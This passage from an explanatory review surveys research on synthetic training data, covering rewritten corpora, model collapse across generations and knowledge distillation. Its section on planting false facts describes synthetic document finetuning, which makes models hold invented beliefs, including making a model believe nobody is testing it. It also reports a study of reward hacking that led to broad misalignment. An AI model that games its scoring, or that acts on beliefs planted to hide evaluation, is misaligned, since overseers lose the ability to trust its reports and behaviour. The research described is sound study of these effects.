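In their second setting, Roberts and colleagues mostly removed this outside knowledge. They limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of natural text and, for each student, trained a rewriter of the same size with one pass through that text. A newly pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they fine-tuned the rewriter on 7 million tokens of rewrites by a much stronger model, GLM-5.2. The rewriter then produced new versions of the natural text.

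The largest students, with 3 billion parameters, had enough compute for 24 passes through the natural text. A student that used all of it to repeat that text ended at 1.512 bits per byte. Its best value, 1.241, came earlier in training, before it began to overfit. A student trained on 71 percent rewrites ended at about 1.16, even though some of its compute was used to produce the rewrites. At all four sizes tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the best run on natural text alone.

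This is strong evidence against the claim that generated data add nothing to what a student learns. It does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because the rewrites need not contain any new information about the world. A student trained repeatedly on the same 5 billion tokens still leaves much of their structure unlearned, and rewording the text helps it learn more, as Finzi and colleagues' argument about limited computing power would predict.

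The 7 million outside tokens equal only 0.14 percent of the natural text, but they may have carried some knowledge as well as a format. In a separate test, Roberts and colleagues post-trained one rewriter more extensively. Its students' loss fell by a further 0.046 bits per byte on average, and 80 percent of that reduction came from two sources, one of them program code. Rewrites helped less with answering questions than with mathematics and code. For the 3-billion-parameter student, natural text alone gave the best predictions of correct answers until the budget exceeded six passes.

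Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, removed the seed texts too. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, write 5 million tokens without any prompt, then fine-tuned it on this unfiltered text. The model improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, although its gain on arithmetic word problems peaked early and then faded. Fine-tuning on an equal amount of text from a public collection did not produce the gains in mathematics and code. The same treatment did not improve Llama 3.2 1B in mathematics and made it worse at code.

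The small Qwen model improved most when trained on its own text, followed by text from a larger model of the same generation. Text from Qwen3-8B, a newer and more capable model, helped less, and text from the Llama model often made it worse. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that compatible text brings out abilities the student acquired in pretraining but does not fully use. That would explain why a model can improve without learning anything new about the world, and why the same text helps one student and harms another. They did not measure compatibility directly, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

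### Enlarging a small dataset

Hospitals and other organisations often want synthetic data because they have too few real examples. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, of which only ten show children. It could train a generator on them and produce 5,000 artificial X-rays of children, but all the generator's information about children's lungs would come from those ten real X-rays.

Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, reach the same conclusion in general terms. Data generated from the original dataset can sometimes smooth a model's decisions and make it less sensitive to quirks in the sample, but it adds no information about the target. In the studies they review, this kind of data did about as well as, or modestly better than, simple methods such as repeating the rare examples. Claims that it makes a dataset more representative are therefore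 probably too strong.

A generator trained on outside data can provide what the original data lack. Kulynych and colleagues describe a project that trained an image generator on external medical collections, including unlabelled images from the places where the classifier would be used. Classifiers trained on a mix of generated and real images were more consistent across groups of patients and performed better at new sites. The hospital's equivalent would be a generator trained on thousands of films from a children's clinic.

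The hospital would still need real, labelled films of children to find out whether the synthetic ones had helped or done harm. A test on its original mix of patients could show an improvement even if the model had become worse for children. A few hundred real examples may be enough for a test when training would take thousands. Kulynych and colleagues consider synthetic data a reasonable option when there are enough real examples to test the model but too few to train it.

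### A model trained only on generated text

SYNTH, the corpus in *It's All Training*, consists of almost 80 billion tokens generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and contains no web pages. For the largest part of the corpus, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote questions about each passage, varying the language, difficulty and type of user. A second model, trained on a frontier model's answers, wrote a reasoned answer to each question using the passage and a related one. The process used every passage about 100 times.

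To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers trained three models with the same 600-million-parameter architecture, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia, and one on educational PDFs collected from the web. The last two could not produce valid multiple-choice answers after pretraining, so the researchers fine-tuned them on about 100 million tokens of conversations and exam questions. The SYNTH model still scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

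Much of this advantage may come from practice at answering questions, since SYNTH consists largely of exercises and the other two models trained on few. The result still shows that generated exercises can be a very efficient way to train a small model. The SYNTH model trailed Qwen3-0.6B by only 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on open-ended ones, although Qwen had trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. The SYNTH model's abilities still depend indirectly on the web, because the models that generated its exercises had trained on large amounts of web text.

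The researchers also measured factual precision. They asked models about 500 subjects of the seed articles, and another model split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the article. Excluding claims that the article neither supported nor contradicted, the article supported 79.3 percent of claims from the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model, 65.7 percent from Qwen3-0.6B, and 77.4 percent from Phi-4-mini, which is six times larger than the SYNTH model. This test favours SYNTH because its models were trained on synthetic data made from those articles.

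On 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the seed articles, the largest SYNTH model declined to answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for seed subjects. When it did answer, its precision was 62 percent, down from 82 percent for seed subjects. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses a similar number of parameters for each token, declined only 7 percent of the time and had a precision of 81 percent. SYNTH models also lagged well behind on benchmarks that test broad web knowledge, such as ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The seed articles therefore largely determined what the SYNTH models knew, and the generators' much wider knowledge did not fill the gaps.

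A fifth of SYNTH's memorization queries call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. Some ask about things that do not exist or are too ambiguous to answer. The researchers included them because every other query comes from a passage that contains its answer, and a model trained only on such queries would learn to answer every question confidently. They credit part of their models' factual precision to this training. The written reasoning also contains symbols for certainty and uncertainty. In all but the smallest model, answers were less accurate when most of the symbols in their reasoning marked uncertainty, so the symbols carry some information about what the model has learned.

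### Planting false facts

Researchers can use the same method to make a model believe a false claim, meaning that it consistently acts and reasons as if the claim were true. They invent the claim, have a generator write thousands of documents in which it is true, and fine-tune a student on them. This is called *synthetic document finetuning*. Safety researchers hope to use it, for example, to make a model believe during a test that nobody is testing it. It also gives the clearest case of a belief that isn't caused by the thing it is about. If a model comes to believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), that belief comes from a researcher's invention, not from how bakers bake cakes.

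In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, a generator wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, which the researchers mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this training with putting the claim in a prompt and with *mechanistic editing*, which changes the weights associated with a fact.

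The researchers tested how far each belief generalized by setting tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. The model trained on the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Training on the generated documents and prompting both usually affected these answers, but mechanistic editing mostly did not.

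The difference between documents and prompts appeared when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a test with Qwen3-32B, more reasoning before answering made almost no difference.

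The researchers also used *probes* to look for signs of disbelief inside the models. Probes are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Ordinary probes classified most planted claims as true. The last column shows the results from a stricter set, trained to separate planted falsehoods from true statements.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Firmness under challenge | Result of strict probes |
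|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS | Mostly firm | None detected |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf | Mostly firm | Two of five detected |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Mostly firm | All detected |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile | All detected |

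The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The results for recent events are less impressive than they look, because Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and planted claims that the events never happened, which the untrained model already tended to find plausible. Generated documents also contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, so a probe may detect traces of that style instead of disbelief. Even so, the probes could not distinguish the most plausible invented claims from genuine knowledge. Inspecting the model alone may not reveal that such a belief has no basis in reality.

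Teaching a model one false fact can also make its other beliefs less accurate. In Sutradhar and Roger (2026), *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, or from places the researchers had made up. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed this.

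Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to avoid training a new model for every fact. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a special tag before it. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without attributing it to the prompt. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. On some indirect questions, this model came close to models trained on one fact each, but it abandoned the false fact more easily when a user challenged it. The training left its sense of what was real largely intact.

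A planted belief may also fail to affect what a model learns later. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, added documents to mid-training that described *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, as acceptable. Earlier work had found that models that learn to reward hack can begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, and that instructions presenting reward hacking as acceptable during training can prevent this. After training on the documents, the models described reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned when reinforcement learning taught them to do it. The instructions did prevent this misalignment in the same setting. Jose and Stastny found that generated documents could predictably steer later learning when they added a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an existing one.

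## Experiments that train successive models on each other's output

Theorems describe how errors grow over successive generations in simple statistical models. Experiments with language and image models show a similar pattern, and the results depend mainly on whether the original data is kept in the training set.

### Fine-tuning on generated Wikipedia text

Much of the worry about model collapse goes back to one experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset of the same size as the original, and repeated the process.

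Fine-tuning OPT-125m on real articles lowered its *perplexity* on such articles from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Later models that trained only on generated text had higher perplexity, by 20 to 28 points on the most natural reading of the paper, but still well below 115. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. That version used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the extra passes may explain part of the difference.

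Later models wrote more passages that the first model would have rated as highly likely, so unusual passages became rarer. They also wrote some passages that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model contradicted itself, describing a church as 18th-century but dating it to the late 19th century. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

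Generating the text with beam search probably contributed to the loss of variety, because beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Penalising repeated phrases made the models worse, doubling their perplexity.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues started by training a language model on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size, and the next model was trained from scratch either on that dataset alone (replacement) or on it and all the earlier data (accumulation). The table gives the models' loss on the original kind of story.

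| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

After ten generations of replacement, GPT-2's loss reached 2.91. It reached 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000, when the researchers generated the stories at a *temperature* of 0.3. Temperature controls randomness, and values below 1 make a model choose its most probable tokens more often.

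Because accumulation gives later models more text, the researchers also ran a version of replacement with datasets as large as those used in accumulation. GPT-2's loss still rose, to 2.18 by the fourth generation, so the original stories mattered and not just the amount of text. It is less clear whether the generated stories helped, because the models made only one pass through their data and were still learning when training stopped. In a test with a fifth of the stories, three passes instead of one lowered the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99. Accumulation may therefore have lowered the loss simply by extending training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tested how well models preserve a fixed machine-written source rather than human writing.

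Accumulation protected image models less completely. Under replacement, networks trained on photographs of faces ended up generating a single face. Under accumulation, their error rose slowly, and the faces they generated still varied in features such as gender but no longer had glasses or other accessories. The same network could still draw the glasses when given a real photograph to reproduce, so a test of reproduction alone would have missed the loss.

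Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Collapse or Thrive?*, 2024) compared replacing earlier data with accumulating it in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. They fitted bell curves, estimated distributions by placing a small bump on every data point, and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 answers to instructions. Replacement led to collapse in all three settings. Accumulation prevented it, although error could still grow very slowly when the size of the bumps was chosen in the simplest way. For bell curves with 100 examples per generation, their formula implies that accumulation preserves about 98 percent of the expected variance indefinitely.

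Full accumulation needs more computing power with each generation, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested a compromise called *accumulate-subsample*. It keeps all the data but trains each model on a random sample of fixed size. By the tenth generation, only about a tenth of the sample is original data. The loss was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. The pattern also held for linear regression and pretraining on TinyStories.

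| Data for each new model | Experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | Shumailov and colleagues; Gerstgrasser and colleagues; Kazdan and colleagues | Clear decline |
| Generated data only, in growing amounts | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Slower decline |
| Latest output and 10 percent of the original data | Shumailov and colleagues | Slight decline |
| Fixed-size sample of all data so far | Kazdan and colleagues | Slow decline, usually levelling off |
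| All data so far | Gerstgrasser and colleagues; Kazdan and colleagues | Little or no decline for text, slow decline for faces |

More generated text slows the damage, but even a small share of original data does much more to contain it.

Kazdan and colleagues then asked whether the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training data. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on many mixtures of real and generated examples and found that both mattered. The number alone explained 59 percent of the variation in loss, and the share alone explained 34 percent. With 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding about 1,000 generated ones lowered the loss. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always raised it. The generator had learned from the same real dataset, so its answers may have given students with few real examples information from examples they never saw.

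### Can a capable model improve on its own text?

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, continued pretraining two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, for three rounds. In each round, they generated a billion tokens with the current model and then trained it on them. For each text, they gave the model either no prompt or 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

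After three rounds, the smaller model's average score on six benchmarks had fallen from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the prompt, and the larger model's had fallen from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original pretraining text also ended higher in every case. The only clear improvement was in the larger model's perplexity, which fell from 9.61 to 9.32 after the first round when it generated text without a prompt. However, its task scores fell in the same round, and its perplexity had risen to 10.24 by the third. These declines are modest, probably in part because each model kept its weights between rounds, whereas each new model in the TinyStories experiment had to learn everything from its training data.

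The researchers checked whether the training settings were to blame by giving the models a billion tokens of real text from the next stage of OLMo-2's pretraining. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6 and the larger model's stayed at 65.3, so the generated text was probably at fault. GPT-4o preferred real text to generated text in at least 77 percent of comparisons, and its preference grew with each round. The variety of the generated text had no consistent relationship with task scores. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool that detects collapse by looking for shrinking variety in a model's outputs, but tools of this kind may miss a fall in scores.

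Filtering helped a little. Keeping only text that was moderately predictable to the smaller model held its average at 59.9 after one round. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse under certain conditions, though that is easier than improving the model.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, the gains come from pipelines designed by people, with carefully written prompts, chosen tasks and quality checks. They note that studies reporting improvement typically use such pipelines. Simple self-training failed for the models in their own experiments, but they did not run a designed pipeline for comparison. Alemohammad and colleagues also provide a counterexample, since they improved the small Qwen model with its own unfiltered text. That model trained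 on only a two-hundredth as much text as each OLMo-2 model wrote per round, so a small amount of such text may help where a large amount does harm.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared pipelines that differed in how they produced and chose questions. In all of them, a strong outside model checked the answers. With Self-Instruct, a standard method in which a model writes new questions itself, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 71.1 to 71.5. The paper's own pipeline identified skills that the model lacked, had it write questions about them, and kept the questions on which its plausible answers disagreed. This raised the average to 72.9, compared with 71.9 for training on human data. The gains are small and depended on an outside model for correct answers,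 but they support the view that pipeline design matters.

### Models that learn from one another

Training data from the web can include text from many other models as well as from a new model's predecessors. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) fine-tuned one copy of OPT-350m on school mathematics problems and two more on different sets of science questions. In each of 15 generations, the models completed prompts from their own subjects, the researchers pooled the results, and each model trained on a mixture of this pool and its initial data.

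When the pool of generated text made up half the training mixture, the models improved on one another's subjects. In one case, a model's loss on another model's subject fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the model that specialized in that subject. The generated text passed on some of what each model had learned from its private examples, which the other models never saw. Errors rose when the pool made up the whole mixture.

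The exchange also made the models' performance on each subject nearly identical. Vu and colleagues warn that if models converge on the same viewpoints, biases could become pervasive. But their experiment measured only loss, and two models with the same loss can still give different answers, so the result is weak evidence that the models' viewpoints converged.

### What goes wrong first

A model's factual accuracy can decline while its text stays fluent. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 1B continue short passages from Wikipedia and fine-tuned it on the results over more than ten generations. Generated text made up 25, 50 or 100 percent of the training data. They tested each generation on 100 questions from each of five MMLU subjects. Accuracy fell first, while the model still answered in the right format and often with high confidence. The model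 eventually produced gibberish when trained only on generated text, but accuracy held up much longer when the share was 25 percent.

One test question was about what two groups in ancient India had jointly opposed. When half the training data were model-generated, the first retrained model gave the correct answer, Brahminic orthodoxy, with a probability of 0.95. The eleventh-generation model gave a wrong answer with a probability of 0.98. But the original model had also answered this question wrongly, so the example does not show a simple loss of knowledge. The prompt format also affected the results. On American history, accuracy collapsed by the sixth generation with worked examples in the prompt, but stayed above chance until about the eighth with a short-answer prompt.

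*ForTIFAI* (2025) suggests why false text can remain fluent. A language model writes one token at a time and cannot go back to correct a mistake. If it gets a name or date wrong, it continues with text that fits the error. The next model then trains on a coherent but false account, which a filter for well-written text would probably keep.

Keisha and colleagues slowed the decline by training only on passages related to world religions. Accuracy on that subject then fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 when they used general passages. They did not report whether the narrower training reduced accuracy on other subjects.

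Damage can also be uneven within one subject. Luo and colleagues found that after training on accumulated synthetic data, Llama 3 8B became better at some mathematical skills it already had, such as problems about money, and worse at weaker ones, such as algebra. An average score across these skills might not show either change.

Minority groups may be at particular risk, though the evidence for this is less direct. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often matter to marginalised groups, but they did not measure errors about any group. In a 2024 paper that Keisha and colleagues cite, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot conclude that training on synthetic data amplifies bias.

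A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 10 percent of a hospital's records describe patients from a minority group, and a generator chooses each patient's group at a temperature of 0.8, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1.25. The group's share falls to 6.0 percent after one generation of replacement and to about 0.1 percent after five. Random sampling alone would not change the group's average share across many runs, but a low temperature reduces it in each generation. Real language models apply temperature to each token, so the size of the effect would differ. Keeping the original records would slow the decline but might not prevent it. In the experiment with faces, glasses disappeared from the generated images even though the photographs that showed them stayed in the training set.

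### How closely the experiments match practice

Vu and colleagues compared published descriptions of the training data for successive Llama, GPT and Phi models. They found that developers reused earlier data and added newly collected web text, and they consider accumulate-subsample the closest match to that practice. Descriptions of the newer models in these families are too vague to confirm this.

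Even the accumulate-subsample experiments leave out two protections. They add only generated data after the first generation, although people keep producing new text, and they don't filter the data as developers do. Kazdan and colleagues therefore call their experiments pessimistic and think collapse is unlikely in practice. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* reports that people at AI companies already see good results from synthetic data. It says Shumailov and colleagues got different results because they discarded the original data and left the generated text unchecked.

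Filtering may not fully prevent accuracy loss when most of the data are synthetic. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues repeatedly continued a model's pretraining in a setting meant to resemble practice. Accuracy fell consistently when the synthetic share was high, and realistic data selection only partly reduced the decline.

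## Experiments on how a teacher's errors and skills reach its student

In the experiments on successive models, each model learned from others of roughly its own ability. Developers more often use distillation to pass the skills of one capable teacher to a smaller student. How closely the student copies the teacher partly determines which of the teacher's errors it inherits. Many students copy less closely than their training objective suggests.

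### How closely students copy

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a student's accuracy from its *fidelity*, which is how closely the student matches its teacher's predictions. The paper's main measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of test images for which the two models choose the same class.

In an easy case, the student copied its teacher closely. The researchers trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on only 200 handwritten digits, and it reached about 85 percent accuracy. They then trained an identical network on the first network's outputs for a much larger set of images. With enough images, the student agreed with its teacher more than 99 percent of the time, so it must have copied nearly all the teacher's mistakes.

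Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. A ResNet-56 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on fewer than 80 percent of test images, even when its training data included generated images. With a teacher that combined five networks, the best of several data strategies reached 86 percent agreement. Some of that agreement came from accuracy rather than copying, since two models agree wherever both are right. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

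A student with the teacher's architecture could in principle match it exactly, so lack of capacity can't explain the gap. Stanton and colleagues found that students failed to match the teacher even on the images they trained on. For a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on training images was 79 percent after 300 passes through the data and only 83 percent after 5,000. It rose to nearly 100 percent when the student started from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights, with the teacher's share at least 37.5 percent. Starting from the teacher's initial weights did not change agreement. Training therefore tends to settle on a different solution from the teacher's unless the student starts close to the teacher's final weights.

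A student can benefit from copying its teacher imperfectly. The ResNet-56 student was more accurate than its teacher, but became less accurate as it agreed with the teacher more, which suggests it may have been averaging out some of the teacher's random errors. When the teacher combined three networks and was more accurate than its student, the student's accuracy rose slightly with agreement. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found, in tests on small datasets, that students gained more from distillation when they agreed more with their teachers. A student with few examples of its own probably gains more from the teacher's knowledge than from averaging out the teacher's errors.

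### Style and skill in language models

Early imitations of ChatGPT showed that a student can copy some things much more easily than others. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on roughly 90,000 conversations and answers collected from ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

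But the imitation models did no better than their base models on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes did worse. When asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another, one imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. The crowd workers had no particular expertise and saw no programming prompts, so they could easily have missed such failures.

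In a narrower experiment, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Training on these examples quickly brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Imitation could therefore improve accuracy where the training data covered the skill, but a broad sample of conversations covered most skills too thinly. Using a larger base model helped more than adding conversations.

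Developers have since trained students on far more teacher output, including written reasoning. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 and the SYNTH models both learned from large amounts of written reasoning, and the smaller SYNTH model came close to a web-trained model of the same size on tests. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation passes on only style. It is consistent with the narrower ChatGPT experiment, because the new data consist largely of exercises in the skills the tests measure. The newer models also differ from the 2023 imitations in many other ways, so comparing them does not show how much the written reasoning contributed.

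A student may also learn to reach good answers without reasoning as its teacher does. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared students' responses with their teachers' on mathematics and instruction-following tasks, measuring how similar they were in wording and meaning. Distillation made the responses more similar than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this similarity did not correlate significantly with the students' performance. These measures are crude, because two correct solutions can look quite different. Even so, a distilled student's written reasoning is weak evidence of how its teacher would have solved the problem.

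### Higher averages and worse hard cases

Distillation can raise a student's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on particular classes. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) trained otherwise identical networks on ImageNet with and without a teacher and compared their accuracy. The table gives the change due to distillation, in percentage points. The last column covers the ten classes, out of 1,000, on which each model did worst.

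| Teacher | Student | All classes | Worst ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | +0.39 | −0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-34 | +0.39 | −2.05 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | −0.09 | −1.00 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | −0.13 | −3.80 |

ImageNet's standard test set has 50 images per class, so a loss of 2.6 points is about 13 images out of 500. One such result could be chance, but the worst classes lost accuracy with all six pairs.

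Whether distillation harms the hardest class depends on the data. It improved accuracy on that class in both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The researchers also tested versions with training images removed so that the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. On the reduced CIFAR-100, distillation still raised average accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy on the hardest class by 1.5. On the reduced CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on the hardest class by 4.4 points, so rarity alone does not predict harm.

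Lukasik and colleagues trace the losses to classes on which the teacher is confidently wrong. They sorted the classes of the unbalanced CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one. The student was generally even less accurate than the teacher on those groups, so it amplified the teacher's errors.

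Distillation can also lower accuracy for some groups of people while raising the average. On UCI Adult, a dataset of census records, it raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. Lukasik and colleagues propose relying less on the teacher, and more on the original labels, for groups that the teacher handles poorly. They report that this improved results for the hardest classes while mostly keeping the average gain. The method requires reliable labels for those groups, both to identify them and to replace the teacher's predictions.

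### Students of debiased teachers

Some developers train a teacher to ignore misleading clues, such as the negations that often mark a contradiction in natural language inference. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested whether this resistance passes to a student. They used eight debiasing methods and standard training on two text datasets, MNLI and QQP, and two image datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds. For each method, they trained a teacher, a student of that teacher, and a model of the student's size without a teacher. They repeated every experiment three times.

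The models were tested on familiar data, which contained the usual clues, and on unfamiliar data, where the clues were misleading. The difference between the two scores, called the *spurious gap*, measures how much a model relies on the clues. Students of the largest teachers agreed with their teachers more on familiar data than on unfamiliar data. The smallest students showed the opposite pattern, and agreed less with larger teachers.

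Teachers outperformed their smaller students on both familiar and unfamiliar data, by up to 5 points on unfamiliar text. Cheng and colleagues conclude that students can amplify the bias left in a partly debiased teacher. But a small model might handle unfamiliar data worse than a large one however it was trained, so comparing the students with models that had no teacher is more informative. Distilled students did better than those models on familiar data and about the same on unfamiliar data, differing by at most about 1 point on text. Distillation thus widened the spurious gap mainly by improving students' performance on data where the clues still worked. A developer who tested only on familiar data would see an improvement that would not carry over to unfamiliar data in use.

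A larger teacher did not reliably help. In one case, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one increased the smallest student's spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. That case used standard training, so it is evidence that bias can grow with the teacher's size, but not that debiasing fails to transfer. Cheng and colleagues propose starting the student from some of the teacher's weights as one remedy. This fits the finding by Stanton and colleagues that a student copies its teacher much better when its starting weights are close to the teacher's.

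### Lost uncertainty

A student trained on a teacher's text usually sees only one of the many answers the teacher could have given to each question. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) examined how this affects the variety of a student's answers and the differences between separately trained students. Ideally, a student's answers would vary as much as its teacher's, and students of the same teacher would behave alike.

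Ten copies of the small model DistilGPT2, trained on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions, gave answers that varied less than their teacher's. A teacher might diagnose pneumonia in 70 percent of its answers about a patient and bronchitis in the other 30 percent. A single sampled answer contains only one of these diagnoses, so a student that memorises it will be too certain. But among 1,000 similar patients, about 300 of the sampled answers would be bronchitis, and a student that generalised across them could learn the teacher's proportions.

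Cui and Pei's other experiments suggest that variety is not always lost. Twenty students that started from the same weights and trained on the same answers varied about as much as their teacher, or slightly more. Classifiers trained only on a teacher's hard labels for handwritten digits also kept most of the teacher's uncertainty. Differences between students were more persistent, and small random changes to DistilGPT2's starting weights made them much larger. These changes also made the students match their teacher less well.

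The paper proposes two corrections. One averages several of the teacher's answers to the same question, which reduces random error. The other combines the teacher's estimate with the student's own, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. With variances of 0.04 for the teacher and 0.01 for the student, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.008. Neither correction addresses systematic error. A teacher that always scored a patient's severity exactly 0.1 too high would have no variance and receive all the weight.

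Both corrections made students more consistent at predicting house prices. The results for language models were less clear. In the table, similarity is between the students' answers and reference answers, and the last column shows how closely a student's variation tracked its teacher's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Teacher's answers per question | Similarity | Variance between students | Match with teacher's variation |
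|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.319 | 0.015 | 0.071 |
| Five, all used for training | 0.353 | 0.017 | 0.138 |
| Five, averaged | 0.365 | 0.017 | 0.144 |
| Five, weighted by variance | 0.365 | 0.017 | 0.152 |

Most of the improvement came simply from using five answers. The students became no more alike, although Cui and Pei describe them as more stable.

### Calibrating a biased teacher

Correcting a biased teacher requires outside information. Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, consider a developer who can check answers to one set of questions, the source, but needs a student that does well on another set, the target. Like residual-as-teacher, their method uses the checked cases to correct the teacher's influence elsewhere. Each round works as follows:

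1. The teacher answers a source question, and the method picks a random position in the answer.
2. The student proposes an alternative to the teacher's token at that position.
3. A pretrained model chooses between the two tokens and completes the answer, which a verifier then scores.
4. If the answer scores well, the method is likely to shift a copy of the teacher towards the chosen token.
5. The student trains to match the adjusted copy on target questions.

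Hu and colleagues prove that the student approaches the best performance possible for a model of its kind, without any checks on target answers. They also construct an example in which direct copying falls short of this. The example has two groups of four yes-or-no questions, and the student must give every question in a group the same probability of "yes". The teacher is ideal on six questions but slightly favours "yes" on the other two, one of which has the answer "no". A direct copy answers "yes" 58 percent of the time in one group and 57 percent in the other, compared with 62 and 50 percent for the best student. Expected accuracy is 51.9 percent for the copy and 53.1 percent for the best student, a small difference.

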